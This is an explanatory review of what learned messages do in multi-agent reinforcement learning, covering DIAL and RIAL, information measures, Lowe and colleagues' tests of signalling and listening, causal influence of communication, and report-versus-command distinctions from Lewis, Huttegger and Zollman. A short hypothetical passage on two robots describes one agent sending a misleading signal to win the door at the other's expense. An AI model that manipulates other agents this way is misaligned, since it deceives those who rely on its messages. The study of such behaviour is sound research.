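# What learned messages do in multi-agent reinforcement learning: information, commands, coordination and manipulation

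## What is a learned message, and what could it be for?

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several agents act in a shared environment and improve by trial and error. An agent is a program, usually a neural network, that receives an observation, chooses an action and gets a number called the reward. A learning algorithm adjusts the network so that actions followed by high reward become more frequent. In many experiments, one agent can also send symbols to another over a channel. The symbols have no preset meanings or rules for when to use them, which is why Lazaridou and Baroni (2020), in *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*, call the communication "emergent".

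A learned message is a symbol that agents come to use regularly through training. It may convey a fact, trigger an action, settle which of two agents moves first, or mislead the receiver into a loss. It may also have no effect, even though it varies with what the sender sees.

### Several agents, each with part of the picture

In most of these experiments, no agent sees the whole situation. The standard model is the partially observable Markov game. At each step, every agent receives a private observation that depends on the environment's state but usually leaves part of it hidden. All the agents then act at once, and each receives its own reward. The next state depends on the current state, the agents' joint action and some chance. "Markov" means that it doesn't also depend on earlier states or actions.

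In symbols, the game has agents 1 to n and states s. Agent i observes oᵢ, chooses an action aᵢ by its policy πᵢ (a rule that gives each action a probability), and receives Rᵢ(s, a), where a = (a₁, …, aₙ) is the joint action. The transition function P(s′ | s, a) gives the probability of each next state. Training aims at a high value of

Uᵢ = E[ Σₜ γᵗ Rᵢ(sₜ, aₜ) ],

the expected sum of agent i's rewards over time, with a discount factor γ, at most 1, that can make later rewards count for less.

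Whether agents' interests are shared or opposed depends on how their reward functions relate. If R₁ = R₂ = … = Rₙ, the agents are a team, and researchers call the game a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Two players with R₁ = −R₂ are pure opponents. Many games fall between these cases. In *Reward-Independent Messaging for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, each agent observes only its own component of the state, and the agents have different rewards but do not compete directly.

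### The channel

With a channel, agent i sends a message mᵢ = fᵢ(oᵢ, hᵢ) before acting, where hᵢ is its memory. The receiving agent j combines the messages it receives into a summary cⱼ and draws its action from πⱼ(oⱼ, cⱼ). *The Five Ws of Multi-Agent Communication*, a survey by Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), uses this notation. The sender's rule for choosing messages and the receiver's rule for responding to them make up a *protocol*.

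The messages may be discrete, chosen from a fixed list of symbols, or continuous, made up of real numbers. In both cases, the formulas for P and Rᵢ include the joint action a but not the message m, so a message can affect its sender's reward only by changing what some reader does.

Economists call messages of this kind *cheap talk*. Lazaridou and Baroni, following Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin, list three properties: the messages cost nothing to send, they do not bind the sender to any later action, and nobody can verify them, so a sender can lie. Game theorists can add cheap talk to any game. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) gives a formal version in which each agent learns its private information, then all agents send a message that everyone observes, and then they act. The agents need not share goals. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning via Communicative World Models*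 (2025) describes a setup in which the sender's return depends entirely on what the receiver does, and the sender's objective may be the same as the receiver's or totally different.

### Two ways to learn a protocol

*Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Assael and colleagues, 2016) compared two ways for two networks to agree on a code that nobody gave them. Researchers still organise the field around these two approaches. An appendix to the paper contains a game small enough to work through by hand.

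Agent 1 sees a random bit s₁ and agent 2 sees a random bit s₂. Agent 1 sends one bit, m. Agent 2 then picks an action a, which is 1 or 2, and the team receives

r = (−1)^(s₁ + s₂ + a),

that is, +1 if the sum is even and −1 if it is odd. Without the message agent 2 averages zero whatever it does, because s₁ is as likely to be 0 as 1. If agent 1 sends m = s₁, agent 2 can complete the sum and collect +1 every time. The reverse code, m = 1 − s₁, works just as well, provided agent 2 reads it the other way round.

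One method, which Foerster and colleagues call reinforced inter-agent learning (RIAL), treats the message as one more action to reinforce with reward. The sender estimates the reward that follows each bit, given what it has seen, and corrects the estimate after every round. At the start, agent 2's actions don't depend on the message, so rewards of +1 and −1 follow either bit equally often. The estimates are zero and the corrections average zero, so agent 1 doesn't learn to prefer either bit. As long as agent 1 sends bits regardless of what it has seen, agent 2 gains nothing by using them. This problem is general, because a sender that finds a useful message is rewarded only if the receiver already interprets it correctly. Otherwise, the reward makes the sender less likely to send that message again.

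The other method, differentiable inter-agent learning or DIAL, lets the message be a real number during training and connects the two networks directly. After each round agent 2 compares its estimate of the reward, Q(s₂, m, a), with the reward r that came. Backpropagation, the standard procedure for tracing an error back through a network, then works out how the error would have changed had m been slightly larger, and carries on through the channel into agent 1. The update to the sender's parameters θ is the average of

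(Q − r) × ∂Q/∂m × ∂m/∂θ.

Early in training Q is close to zero, so the sign of the first factor depends on r, which flips whenever s₁ flips. The push on the message after s₁ = 0 is therefore opposite to the push after s₁ = 1. These pushes do not cancel as long as agent 2's estimate responds at least a little to m, and responds differently for different combinations of s₂ and a. A randomly initialised network almost always meets both conditions. The two outputs therefore drift apart, and the message begins to carry information about s₁. Once training ends, a threshold turns the real number back into a 0 or a 1. Noise on the channel during training prepares the messages for this step by driving them towards two well-separated values.

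The difference showed up in larger games too. In one, each agent saw a handwritten digit and had to name its partner's digit after exchanging one bit per step, for four usable bits in all. DIAL learned a binary code for the digits, while RIAL failed to learn. Another game was based on a riddle about prisoners who can communicate only through a light switch. Every method found an optimal policy with three agents, but with four, RIAL agents that did not share network weights did no better than agents with no channel.

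These results date from 2016 and come from small problems. Later work has kept looking for ways to combine the two approaches; *Learning what to say and how precisely* (2025) is about messages that are both discrete and differentiable. The choice between reward and gradient also affects what kind of thing a message is. Lazaridou and Baroni object that a continuous channel effectively gives each agent access to the other's internal states and turns the pair into a single large network. On their view, only a discrete channel, where each agent must treat the other as part of its environment, makes the simulation "genuinely 'multi-agent'". Under DIAL, the receiver's error trains the sender, so the sender's messages change in whatever direction improves the receiver's estimates. This is harmless in a team, but between rivals it would train the sender to be helpful in ways that its own reward might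 never have produced.

### Bits, and stable arrangements

Two tools from outside machine learning recur throughout this literature. One is a measure of how much a message reveals. The *entropy* of a variable X is the average uncertainty about its value,

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

and for a fair bit this gives −(½ log₂ ½ + ½ log₂ ½) = 1 bit. (With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and 1 bit is about 0.69 nats.) The *mutual information* between X and Y is the amount by which knowing Y reduces that uncertainty: I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y). In the game above, a sender that always transmits m = s₁ leaves no doubt about s₁, so I(s₁; m) = 1 − 0 = 1 bit. A sender that always transmits 0 scores 1 − 1 = 0.

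The choice of variables in the formula matters. Suppose both agents play the game perfectly. Agent 2's action then always depends on the message, but I(m; a) is zero because the right response to m = 1 is one action when s₂ = 0 and the other when s₂ = 1, and these cases balance. With s₂ held fixed, the mutual information is one bit. Someone who compared only messages and actions would wrongly conclude that agent 2 ignored the messages.

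The other tool is *equilibrium*. A policy is a best response if no other policy would earn its agent more, given what the other agents do. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) writes this as BRᵢ(π₋ᵢ) = arg max Uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ), where π₋ᵢ denotes the other agents' policies. The agents are in equilibrium when each policy is a best response to the rest, so no agent can earn more by changing only its own policy.

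The game has several equilibria. In one, agent 1 sends s₁ and agent 2 takes it at face value. In another, agent 1 sends the opposite of s₁ and agent 2 reverses it. In a third, agent 1 sends random bits and agent 2 ignores them. Agent 1 then gains nothing by sending informative messages, because agent 2 ignores them, and agent 2 gains nothing by reading random bits. Game theorists call this a *babbling equilibrium*, and *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* links it to a common outcome in reinforcement learning, where agents ignore the channel. The zero corrections that stall RIAL are the same problem as it appears in the learning algorithm. So agents may fail to learn a useful protocol even when both would benefit from one, and when they do learn one, the role of each symbol depends on chance in that training run.

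### Two robots and one door

Suppose robots A and B work on opposite sides of a wall with one narrow door. A can send B a 1 or a 0. Over many days of training, B has learned to drive through the door after a 1 and to stay away from it after a 0. What is the symbol for?

Perhaps a crate sometimes stands on A's side, where B cannot see it, and A sends 1 when the floor is clear and 0 when it is not. B combines this with information only B has, such as its battery level or the load it is carrying, and might take the long way round despite a 1 if its load is fragile. The message is then a *report*, because it describes the state of the world and leaves the receiver to choose what to do. Philosophers also call such messages indicative or assertive.

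Or perhaps A sends 1 when the floor is clear, when the crate is light enough for B to push aside, or when A needs help with a pallet. B drives through in every case, without knowing which of these holds. This message is a *command* (also called an imperative or directive message). It fixes the receiver's action without identifying the state that makes the action right. Commands and reports can be hard to tell apart by observing behaviour, because when a receiver has only one sensible response to each fact, reporting the fact leads to the same behaviour as ordering the response. Separating them requires a formal criterion.

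If the crate is removed and both robots can see the whole floor, A has nothing to tell B about it. Each robot wants to go through the door, but they jam if they enter together. If A sends 1 when B should go first and 0 when A will go first, the robots stop colliding. This message is a *coordination signal*, which helps agents settle on compatible actions whether or not it carries information about the world. A coordination signal that indicates what the sender is about to do, like A's 0, is also an *intention message*.

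So far A and B have worked for a common score. Now suppose each robot earns reward only for its own deliveries. When A sends 0, there is usually still a crate on the floor, so B does better by continuing to heed the message. But occasionally A sends 0 when the floor is clear, B makes the detour, and A has the door to itself. A workable first definition of *manipulation* is sending a message that benefits the sender and harms the receiver, as A does here, though writers differ on what counts.

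In the remaining case, B now drives the same way whatever symbol it receives. The symbol still varies with what A sees, because A's network computes its steering and its symbol from the same internal features. This makes the symbol a *by-product signal*. An engineer with a log of A's camera could decode it, whereas babbling contains nothing to decode, but it has no more effect than babbling.

In each case except the last, the message has a *function*, meaning the effect on the receiver that explains why training kept the sender sending it. None of this assumes that a robot intends, believes or wants anything. "Command" and "manipulation" describe what a message does between a sender and a receiver, and either term can apply to messages between two very simple networks.

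### Why the function is an open question

Much of the technical literature defines learned messages from the outset as a way to share information. Foerster and colleagues wrote that agents must learn protocols "in order to share information that is needed to solve the tasks", and that agents have an incentive to communicate only where some of the state is hidden from them. Zaiem and Bennequin (2019), in *Learning to Communicate in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, attribute the same view of the incentive to most papers in the area. *SANEmerg* (2026), a framework for networks of AI agents, still defines emergent messages as something agents learn in order "to exchange information with each other". Wittner (2026), in *Communication Methods in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a review of 29 publications, describes communication as a way to combine agents' individual observations into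 a fuller picture of the global state.

This view is partly right. In the two-bit game, a protocol can raise the reward only if m carries information about s₁. But a command carries information too. If A orders B through the door only under certain conditions, the order is correlated with those conditions, so the mutual information between message and state is above zero. "Sharing information" in this statistical sense covers reports, commands and many manipulative messages, so it doesn't distinguish which of them the agents have learned. The channel is also useful to the robots that see the whole floor, even though neither lacks any fact about it.

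The broadest recent survey, by Chen and colleagues, does better on this point. It considers about 400 works published up to August 2024, from hand-designed protocols through channels trained end to end to language models that talk to one another in ordinary language. It gives communication two roles, sharing local observations and aligning policies. It also connects learned messages with speech act theory, the philosophical view that to say something is to do something, such as request or promise, and it mentions misinformation as a possible move in adversarial games. The survey therefore covers most of the candidate functions, but it doesn't provide a way to assign them to actual systems. Its comparison of twenty methods by what the agents communicate lists seventeen under "past knowledge" and three under "future knowledge". Those labels describe the kind of content in a message, but not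 whether the receiver, after training, treats it as a fact to weigh or an order to carry out.

Some designers have begun to build messages for a particular function. *Learning Communication Skills in Multi-task Multi-agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that sharing encoded observations "does not explicitly account for coordination", and adds a training term that raises the mutual information between an agent's messages and its own actions. *Communicating Plans, Not Percepts* (2025), as its title indicates, favours messages about what agents plan to do over messages about what they observe. A message's function may also depend on the game. In *Emergent Language*, a survey of 181 publications, Peters, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2024) suggest that meaningful communication might emerge among cooperating agents but not in a fully competitive or manipulative setting. They also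 suggest that a partly competitive setting might be vital if agents are to learn to detect lies.

The usual evidence that communication works is that agents with a channel score higher than agents without one. Lazaridou and Baroni warn that even a drop in success after removing the channel does not prove much, because the extra network capacity that comes with a channel may have helped the agents learn without any communication. The argument comes from Lowe and colleagues, who in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (2019) require both that a message depend on what its sender sees or does (positive signalling) and that it change the receiver's beliefs or behaviour (positive listening). Even when a gain passes both tests, the messages could be serving any of several functions. Cutting the link between A and B will reduce deliveries whether A had been describing the floor,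 giving orders or settling whose turn it was.

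## How can we tell that a message does anything at all?

A trained sender's messages can look like a language even if no other agent has ever acted on them. So before asking what a message is for, a researcher has to show that it does something. In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, the standard reference on this problem, Ryan Lowe and colleagues trained agents that appeared to announce their next moves, but found that the other agents almost completely ignored the messages. They also reviewed the measures of communication used in deep reinforcement learning papers at the time. Most of these were based only on the sender's behaviour, and only one aimed to detect listening.

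### Signalling and listening

Lowe and colleagues give formal definitions of their two conditions for communication. Write m̄ for the sequence of messages that an agent sends in an episode, and ō and ā for its observations and actions. The agent shows *positive signalling* if m̄ is statistically dependent on ō or on ā. An agent with policy π shows *positive listening* if there is some message m from another agent for which

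‖π(o, **0**) − π(o, m)‖ > 0,

where **0** is a string of zeros in place of the message. The distance is between the courses of events that would follow, on average, in the two cases.

These definitions are loose. Lowe and colleagues concede that most agents with a channel will meet them to some degree, so it is more useful to ask how much an agent signals or listens. Their experiments also show that an agent can signal even when the receiver doesn't listen, although the sender gains nothing by doing so.

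### Talk before a move

In a matrix game, two players each pick an action, and a table gives each player's reward for every pair of actions. Lowe and colleagues let the players exchange messages before acting. One player, chosen at random, sends a symbol. The other sees it and replies with a symbol, and then both act simultaneously. The games had 2, 4 or 8 actions per player, with 4, 6 or 10 symbols respectively. Before every round, the experimenters drew new rewards for each player separately from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 3, so the players' interests overlapped in some rounds and clashed in others.

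Both agents see both reward tables, so neither has any hidden fact about the world to report. But neither knows what the other is about to do, so if messages helped in these games, we would expect them to tell the other agent what the sender intends to do.

Each agent was a small neural network whose last hidden layer fed separate outputs for the action, the message and an estimate of the reward. The experimenters trained the agents with REINFORCE, a basic algorithm that makes choices more likely when they lead to a higher reward than expected.

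### Three scores

*Speaker consistency* (SC) is the mutual information between an agent's message and its own next action:

SC = Σₐ Σₘ p(a, m) ln [ p(a, m) / (p(a) p(m)) ].

p(a, m) is the share of rounds in which the agent sent m and then did a. *Instantaneous coordination* (IC) uses the same formula, except that a is the other agent's action. IC was the only existing measure meant to detect listening. Both scores come from earlier work by Natasha Jaques and colleagues, and both are calculated from counts over many rounds.

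Experimenters measure the *causal influence of communication* (CIC) by intervention. They stop the game just before the receiver acts, insert each possible message in turn, and record the probabilities that the receiver's network gives to its actions. The calculation below uses a game with two messages, 0 and 1, and two actions, left and right, in which the agents do best by choosing the same action.

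1. Draw a game and fix what both agents observe.
2. Find how likely the sender is to send each message in this game. Suppose p(0) = p(1) = 0.5.
3. Insert each message and read off the receiver's response. Suppose it goes left with probability 0.9 after a 0, and with probability 0.1 after a 1.
4. Multiply to get the joint probabilities: 0.45 for (0, left), 0.05 for (0, right), 0.05 for (1, left) and 0.45 for (1, right). Adding over messages gives p(left) = p(right) = 0.5.
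5. Put these into the mutual information formula. The two large cells each contribute 0.45 × ln(0.45/0.25) = 0.2645, and the two small ones 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.25) = −0.0805. The total is 0.368 nats, out of a possible ln 2 = 0.693.
6. Repeat for many games and average the results.

If the receiver ignores the message, its response in step 3 is the same whether the message is 0 or 1. Every fraction inside the logarithm is then 1, so the score is zero.

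IC can miss listening that depends on context, as the simple comparison of messages and actions did in the two-bit game. If we add a second, equally common game in which the agents do best by choosing different actions, the receiver reverses its response. CIC still averages 0.368, but IC is exactly zero because it pools the two games before computing anything. Lowe and colleagues make the same objection using their random reward tables, where a receiver that always makes the best reply to a truthful announcement would have an expected IC of zero.

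IC can also be positive when the receiver isn't listening. Suppose both robots can see a crate by the door. A's network happens to vary its symbol with the crate, and B stays away because it can see the crate. The message and the action are then correlated, although B ignores the message. Lowe and colleagues' summary of the measures counts a positive IC as sufficient evidence of listening, which seems too generous when the two agents share observations. For CIC, they advise holding fixed everything else that could affect the receiver's action, which prevents the false inference about the crate.

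CIC can miss a message's influence too, because of step 2. If a sender always uses the same symbol in a given game, p(m) = 1 for that symbol and CIC is zero, even if the receiver would have responded to every other symbol. Giving all the messages equal weight would solve this. The problem was probably mild in these experiments, because the senders remained fairly unpredictable. The entropy of their messages averaged 1.116 nats in the two-action games, compared with 1.386 for choosing among the four symbols at random.

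### Signals that nobody reads

The trained agents were communicating by the usual standards. In the two-action games, their speaker consistency was 0.187 in one set of tests, compared with 0.001 for random messages. Their *context independence*, which measures how closely individual symbols correspond to individual concepts, was 0.408, compared with 0.137. A plot of one pair's policies showed one agent clearly signalling its next action.

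Lowe and colleagues then trained agents with a scrambled channel. Each agent still produced a message, but the other agent received a random symbol instead. In other runs, they left the message output untrained or gave each agent separate networks for messages and actions.

| Training condition | SC, 2 actions | SC, 4 actions | SC, 8 actions | Reward, 2 actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary channel | 0.202 | 0.510 | 0.541 | 1.43 |
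| Scrambled channel | 0.198 | 0.487 | 0.597 | 1.42 |
| Untrained message output | 0.171 | 0.428 | 0.686 | 1.39 |
| Separate networks | 0.028 | 0.124 | 0.020 | 1.41 |

Under scrambling, no message an agent sent could reach the other agent, so none could affect the sender's reward. The sender's messages still tracked its own actions as closely as before, and it received as much reward, so these messages were by-product signals.

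The message predicts the action because both outputs share hidden layers. The last hidden layer represents each game as a point in a high-dimensional space, and the action output can only divide that space with flat boundaries. Training therefore moves apart the points for games that call for different actions. The message output also divides this space with flat boundaries. Even with random weights, such a boundary will usually leave more of one group on one side than on the other, so the message predicts the action. When Lowe and colleagues plotted the hidden layer's activity for 100 games, the points separated by action in the shared network but not in a network that produced only messages.

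The paper says that speaker consistency "completely disappears" with separate networks, which is fair for the games with 2 and 8 actions. With 4 actions it is still 0.124, well above the 0.008 for random messages. Some remaining consistency is not very surprising, since both networks still receive the same reward tables as input.

The CIC results need more careful reading. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* gives average scores of 1.408, 1.797 and 2.303 for the three sizes of game, and says that the lowest possible scores, where changing the message has no effect, are 1.386, 1.792 and 2.303. But the formula gives zero in that case. The printed minima equal ln 4, ln 6 and ln 10, the logarithms of the number of symbols, so the published scores appear to include a constant that ordinary mutual information does not have. Subtracting it leaves averages of 0.022, 0.005 and 0.000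 nats. (These differences are arithmetic on the published figures; the paper does not report them.)

The paper also reports that CIC lay within 2% of its minimum in 89.3% of the two-action games, and in 97.9% and 99.9% of the larger ones. The 2% is a share of the raised minimum, so in the two-action games the true score could still be as high as about 0.028 nats. With two equally likely messages, a receiver could reach that score by going left 62% of the time after one message and 38% of the time after the other. The CIC figures for these games therefore support the claim that messages had little effect, but not that they had none. The scrambling experiment is better evidence that the messages were useless, because agents that received pure noise did just as well.

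The receivers made no use of these signals because they could already work out the opponent's likely move from the reward tables, and the signals added nothing to that. Even an accidental correlation between message and move could have helped a receiver, so Lowe and colleagues trained additional networks, known as probes, to predict the opponent's action with and without its message. Leaving the message out made no significant difference to the probes' accuracy.

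The same pattern appeared when agents played repeatedly, remembered the last five rounds and learned by a different algorithm. In two-action games, speaker consistency was 0.169 with an ordinary channel, 0.195 with a scrambled one and 0.016 with separate networks. These results come from small networks in small games. Lowe and colleagues conjecture that the failure can happen wherever actions and messages share network layers, a common design in reinforcement learning, but they do not claim that it happens often.

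### Removing the channel

There are several ways to run the usual comparison of scores with and without a channel, and they don't test the same thing.

One test is to train some agents with a channel and others without, then compare their rewards. Lowe and colleagues accept a higher reward with the channel as sufficient evidence of communication. *Learning to Ground Multi-Agent Communication with Autoencoders* (2021) uses this gain as its measure of listening, and finds none beyond the margin of error for agents trained by reinforcement learning alone. But as Lazaridou and Baroni point out, a gain may come from the extra network capacity that a channel adds. Agents may also use a channel without earning a higher reward than agents that lack one, since those agents may do just as well by learning a convention, such as always letting the same robot go first.

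Another way is to train agents with a channel and then set every message to zero at test time. This keeps the agents the same before and after, but neural networks can behave erratically on inputs unlike those in their training. A receiver whose input has always been one of four symbols has never seen a row of zeros, so its performance may collapse even if the symbols carried no information. In that case, the drop in reward shows only that the network needs familiar input. The formal definition of positive listening is open to the same objection, since it also compares a message with a row of zeros.

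Scrambling the channel during training avoids both difficulties. The agents have the same network with the same number of weights, and the receiver gets used to real symbols. Only the connection between what one agent sends and what the other receives is missing. If agents with an ordinary channel earn more reward than agents trained with a scrambled one, the gain is hard to explain except by communication.

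If all the receiver's weights on the message inputs are zero, the messages cannot affect it. But nonzero weights prove little about whether they do. In the matrix games, these weights were about as large as the weights on the reward tables, although the messages had almost no effect.

A test that disturbs part of an exchange covers only that part. Lazaridou and Baroni cite two studies in which agents learned to pass information through the number of turns they took before ending the game, regardless of what they said. Scrambling the symbols would leave that information intact.

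### Effects that come later

One-step CIC measures a message's effect only on the receiver's next action. This is enough in a matrix game that ends after one move. But if A tells B which way to turn at a junction five steps ahead, B's next move will be to continue down the corridor whatever the message was. CIC at that step is zero, even though the message determines where B ends up. Lowe and colleagues suggested sampling some alternative messages and following the receiver's behaviour for longer, but left the details to later work.

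Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues (2019), in *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, measured the effect of all the messages so far on the current action. Let xₜ be everything the receiver has seen, done and been sent up to time t, and let x′ₜ be the same history with the messages taken out. Their multi-step version is

CIC(xₜ) = H(aₜ | x′ₜ) − H(aₜ | xₜ),

the amount by which knowing the messages reduces uncertainty about the action. At the junction this is above zero, because B's turn depends on a message from five steps earlier.

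The first term requires a receiver without access to the messages. Eccles and colleagues obtain one by running the receiver's network a second time with zeros in place of the messages, and training this second run to predict what the receiver does when it has them. Zeros become a familiar input that means "message unknown", which deals with the problem of blanking. They then estimate CIC as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two outputs, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. In their experiments, they used a closely related quantity to train agents to listen.

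The formula still misses some delayed effects, because the history x′ₜ includes what the receiver has seen and done since the message arrived. Once the message has led B to turn left, for example, B's view of the left-hand corridor may be enough to explain its later moves. The formula then counts the turn as an effect of the message, but not the moves that followed from it.

A more direct approach is to change the messages and observe how the receiver responds. In a game called Treasure Hunt, a finder can locate treasure at the bottom of one of four tunnels but can never reach it. A collector can reach it but has to search slowly. The finder sends one of five symbols at each step. Eccles and colleagues let the game run for 100 steps, then replaced every message with the symbol that most strongly indicated a particular tunnel. They timed how long the collector took to reach a point in that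 tunnel just short of where it could see the treasure. In one pair of agents the average fell from 100.6 steps to 36.1, and in another from 85.4 to 41.3.

This test has several advantages over blanking. The collector knew the symbol from training, the outcome could come many steps later, and the treasure was out of view, so it could not have attracted the collector. However, the experimenters chose the two pairs for their median and best final reward, so the result shows that these collectors responded to messages but doesn't show how often collectors learn to do so.

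In a conversation, a message may change only what the other agent says next, which a measure based on actions alone would miss. Peters and colleagues describe a *message effect* score, by Diane Bouchacourt and Marco Baroni, that counts both the receiver's next action and its next message as the response. The score compares the response to the actual message with the average response over alternatives the sender might have sent.

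### Prediction and sensitivity

Some later measures are easier to compute but do not involve intervention. In *Learning Emergent Discrete Message Communication for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2021) trained a classifier to predict an agent's action from the messages it had received, and treated high accuracy as a sign of positive listening. To measure positive signalling, they predicted the action from the message the agent itself had sent. In their task, four predators hunt prey on a grid, and at least two must close in together.

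The crate problem also applies here, because two predators next to the same prey see much of the same scene. One agent's message may therefore predict the other's move even if the other ignores the message. A second problem is that the classifier's input contains traces of what the receiver saw, along with what the others sent. This is because each agent receives a weighted mixture of the messages, and its network computes the weights partly from its own observation.

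Another experiment in the same paper gives better evidence of listening. Li and colleagues replaced one agent's messages with random ones, and separately with messages a person chose using a map of which symbols the agents used in which situations. The agents did better with the person's messages than with random ones, and slightly worse than with the agent's own. Only the choice of symbols differed, so the other agents must have been responding to them.

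The original definition of listening also doesn't measure how finely a receiver tells messages apart. Suppose robot B stops when the message is any of three symbols and drives on when it is silence. B is listening, but it responds to all three symbols in the same way. Cope and Schoots (2021), in *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods*, call positive listening "a relatively weak demand". In their stricter version, a receiver listens to a message with *sensitivity* s if it responds differently to that message than to at least s other messages. B's sensitivity to each of the three symbols is 1. It would be 3 if B had a different response to each symbol and to silence.

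They also refine positive signalling. Let V be everything an agent has observed and done so far. Its next message signals a part W of that history when P(m | V) ≠ P(m | V without W), meaning that W still affects the message after the rest has been taken into account. Speaker consistency misses messages about past observations if they have no bearing on the sender's next move, and this definition helps to detect them.

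In their survey, Peters and colleagues find that speaker consistency and instantaneous coordination are fairly well established but used less often than measures of how messages map onto meanings. A study can therefore describe in detail what messages mean without testing whether any agent responds to them.

### What influence leaves open

In one Treasure Hunt pair, the finder goes to the rightmost tunnel and stays there. When it sends a particular symbol, the treasure is in that tunnel about 75% of the time. Eccles and colleagues describe the symbol as reporting whether the treasure is there. But when they forced the channel to repeat the symbol, they measured the collector's arrival, and an order to go to the rightmost tunnel would have produced the same result.

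CIC has the same limitation. Lowe and colleagues note that an agent might send a message to share an observation, to get another agent to act, or to reveal what it has already done, and they call for new measures to distinguish these cases. CIC can't distinguish them because its formula compares the receiver's responses within one fixed situation. It therefore doesn't show how the message varies with the state of the world, which a test for reports and commands would have to examine. The formula also contains no rewards, so a receiver misled by a message can score as high as one helped by an honest message.

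## What separates a report from a command?

The philosopher David Lewis encountered this question in *Convention* (1969), where he used a simple game to explain how signals could get meanings without an earlier language in which people agreed on them. The signals in the game acquire a meaning, but it can be read as either a statement about the world or an instruction. Most later proposals try to remove this ambiguity by adding something to the game.

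### One code, two readings

The game has a sender and a receiver. The world is in one of two equally likely states, w₁ or w₂. The sender sees the state and sends one of two messages, m₁ or m₂. The receiver sees only the message and chooses one of two acts, α₁ or α₂. Both players earn 1 if the act fits the state (α₁ in w₁, α₂ in w₂) and 0 otherwise.

One of Lewis's examples was the lantern code of the American Revolution. The sexton of a Boston church would hang one lantern if the British army was coming by land and two if it was coming by sea, and Paul Revere would prepare the matching defence. Planer and Godfrey-Smith call this act–state coordination in *Communication and Representation Understood as Sender-Receiver Coordination*, and contrast it with act–act coordination, where the players only need to fit their acts to each other.

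Each player has four possible rules. The sender can match messages to states in either of two ways, always send m₁, or always send m₂. The receiver can likewise match acts to messages in either of two ways, or always choose the same one of the two acts. Of the sixteen combinations, two give a payoff of 1 in every round, two always give 0, and the other twelve give ½ on average. Lewis called the two perfect combinations *signalling systems*. They are strict equilibria, meaning a player who changes its rule alone does worse.

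Players can reach a signalling system without reasoning about each other. Ryan Chen's *Marking Indicatives and Imperatives* (2025) describes a basic form of reinforcement learning that uses urns. The sender has an urn for each state, holding one ball for each message, and the receiver has an urn for each message, holding one ball for each act. In every round, each player draws a ball from the relevant urn, sends the message or performs the act it stands for, and puts it back. If the act was right, both players add another ball of the kind they drew, which makes the same choice more likely next time.

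Suppose the players have learned to use m₁ for w₁ and to answer it with α₁. Then "the state is w₁" and "do α₁" are both good translations of m₁. The message carries one bit of information about the state and one bit about the act. A longer record of play wouldn't help us choose between the translations, because w₁, m₁ and α₁ always occur together.

Mistakes don't distinguish reports from commands in Lewis's game either. *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* (Millikan, 1995) borrows Elizabeth Anscombe's example of a grocery list. If a shopping list doesn't match what is in the bag, the contents of the bag are wrong, but if an inventory doesn't match, the list is wrong. But in Lewis's game, neither player adds a ball after a failure, so the learning process is the same whether the sender misdescribed the state or the receiver disobeyed.

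### Who does the thinking?

Lewis suggested distinguishing reports from commands by who has to deliberate. If the receiver must work out what to do and the sender need not, the signal is indicative, or a report. If the sender must work it out and the receiver only has to act, the signal is imperative, or a command. If both descriptions fit, it is neutral. Planer and Godfrey-Smith express the same idea in terms of discretion, calling a signal indicative when the receiver has more freedom in how to respond than the sender has in what to send.

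Huttegger (2007) turned this suggestion into a game in *Evolutionary explanations of indicatives and imperatives*. The sender chooses a message and the receiver chooses an act, and each also chooses whether to deliberate. In w₁ the players earn 1 only if the sender deliberates and the receiver does α₁ without deliberating. In w₂ they earn 1 only if the sender does not deliberate and the receiver deliberates and does α₂.

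The alarm calls of California ground squirrels show why payoffs might take this form. The squirrels have one call for predators in the air and another for predators on the ground, but they sometimes give the "air" call for a ground predator that is close and the "ground" call for a bird that is far away. The calls seem to track urgency better than predator type. A squirrel may not survive if it stops to think after an urgent call, but it has time to choose a response after the other call.

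Each player in Huttegger's game has sixteen strategies. The game has 54 equilibria in which nobody randomises, but only two are strict. He simulated evolution by letting strategies with above-average payoffs become more common in each generation, and the populations always reached one of these two equilibria, each about half the time. In both, the sender deliberates when sending one message, which therefore counts as a command, and the other message counts as a report. When players instead earned ½ for some mistakes about who should deliberate, about 80% of runs still reached one of the two best equilibria. In the rest, one player always deliberated and the other never did.

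These results show that players can learn to divide the work of deliberating when the payoffs require it, but they reveal less about the messages. Chen reports Kevin Zollman's objection that at Huttegger's equilibria every message still identifies both the state and the act, just as in Lewis's game. The criterion would also be hard to apply to a pair of neural networks. Huttegger counts any mechanism that processes information as deliberation, but a network of fixed size does the same amount of computation whichever message it sends or receives.

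### What a message leaves open

In 2011, Zollman proposed defining the difference by information alone. A report carries full information about the state but not about the act, and a command does the reverse. In Lewis's game, full information about one is full information about the other, so Zollman used a game in which one sender can send different messages to two receivers, who must act differently from each other. In state w₁, receiver 1 should do α₁ and receiver 2 should do α₂, and in state w₂ they should swap. (The payoff rule printed in Chen's account has the acts in the same order in both states, but the equilibria he describes succeed in w₂ only if the acts swap.)

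In one successful code, the sender sends both receivers m₁ in w₁ and m₂ in w₂. Receiver 1 responds to m₁ with α₁, while receiver 2 responds to it with α₂. Zollman called this an assertive equilibrium. In the directive alternative, the sender sends m₁ to whichever receiver should do α₁ and m₂ to the other, and each message prompts the same act from either receiver.

If we ignore who received a message in the record, m₁ under the assertive code shows that the state was w₁, but the act that followed is equally likely to have been α₁ or α₂. Under the directive code, m₁ shows that the act was α₁, but the state is equally likely to have been w₁ or w₂. Both codes earn the maximum reward in every round, so we can't tell from the reward which one the players have learned.

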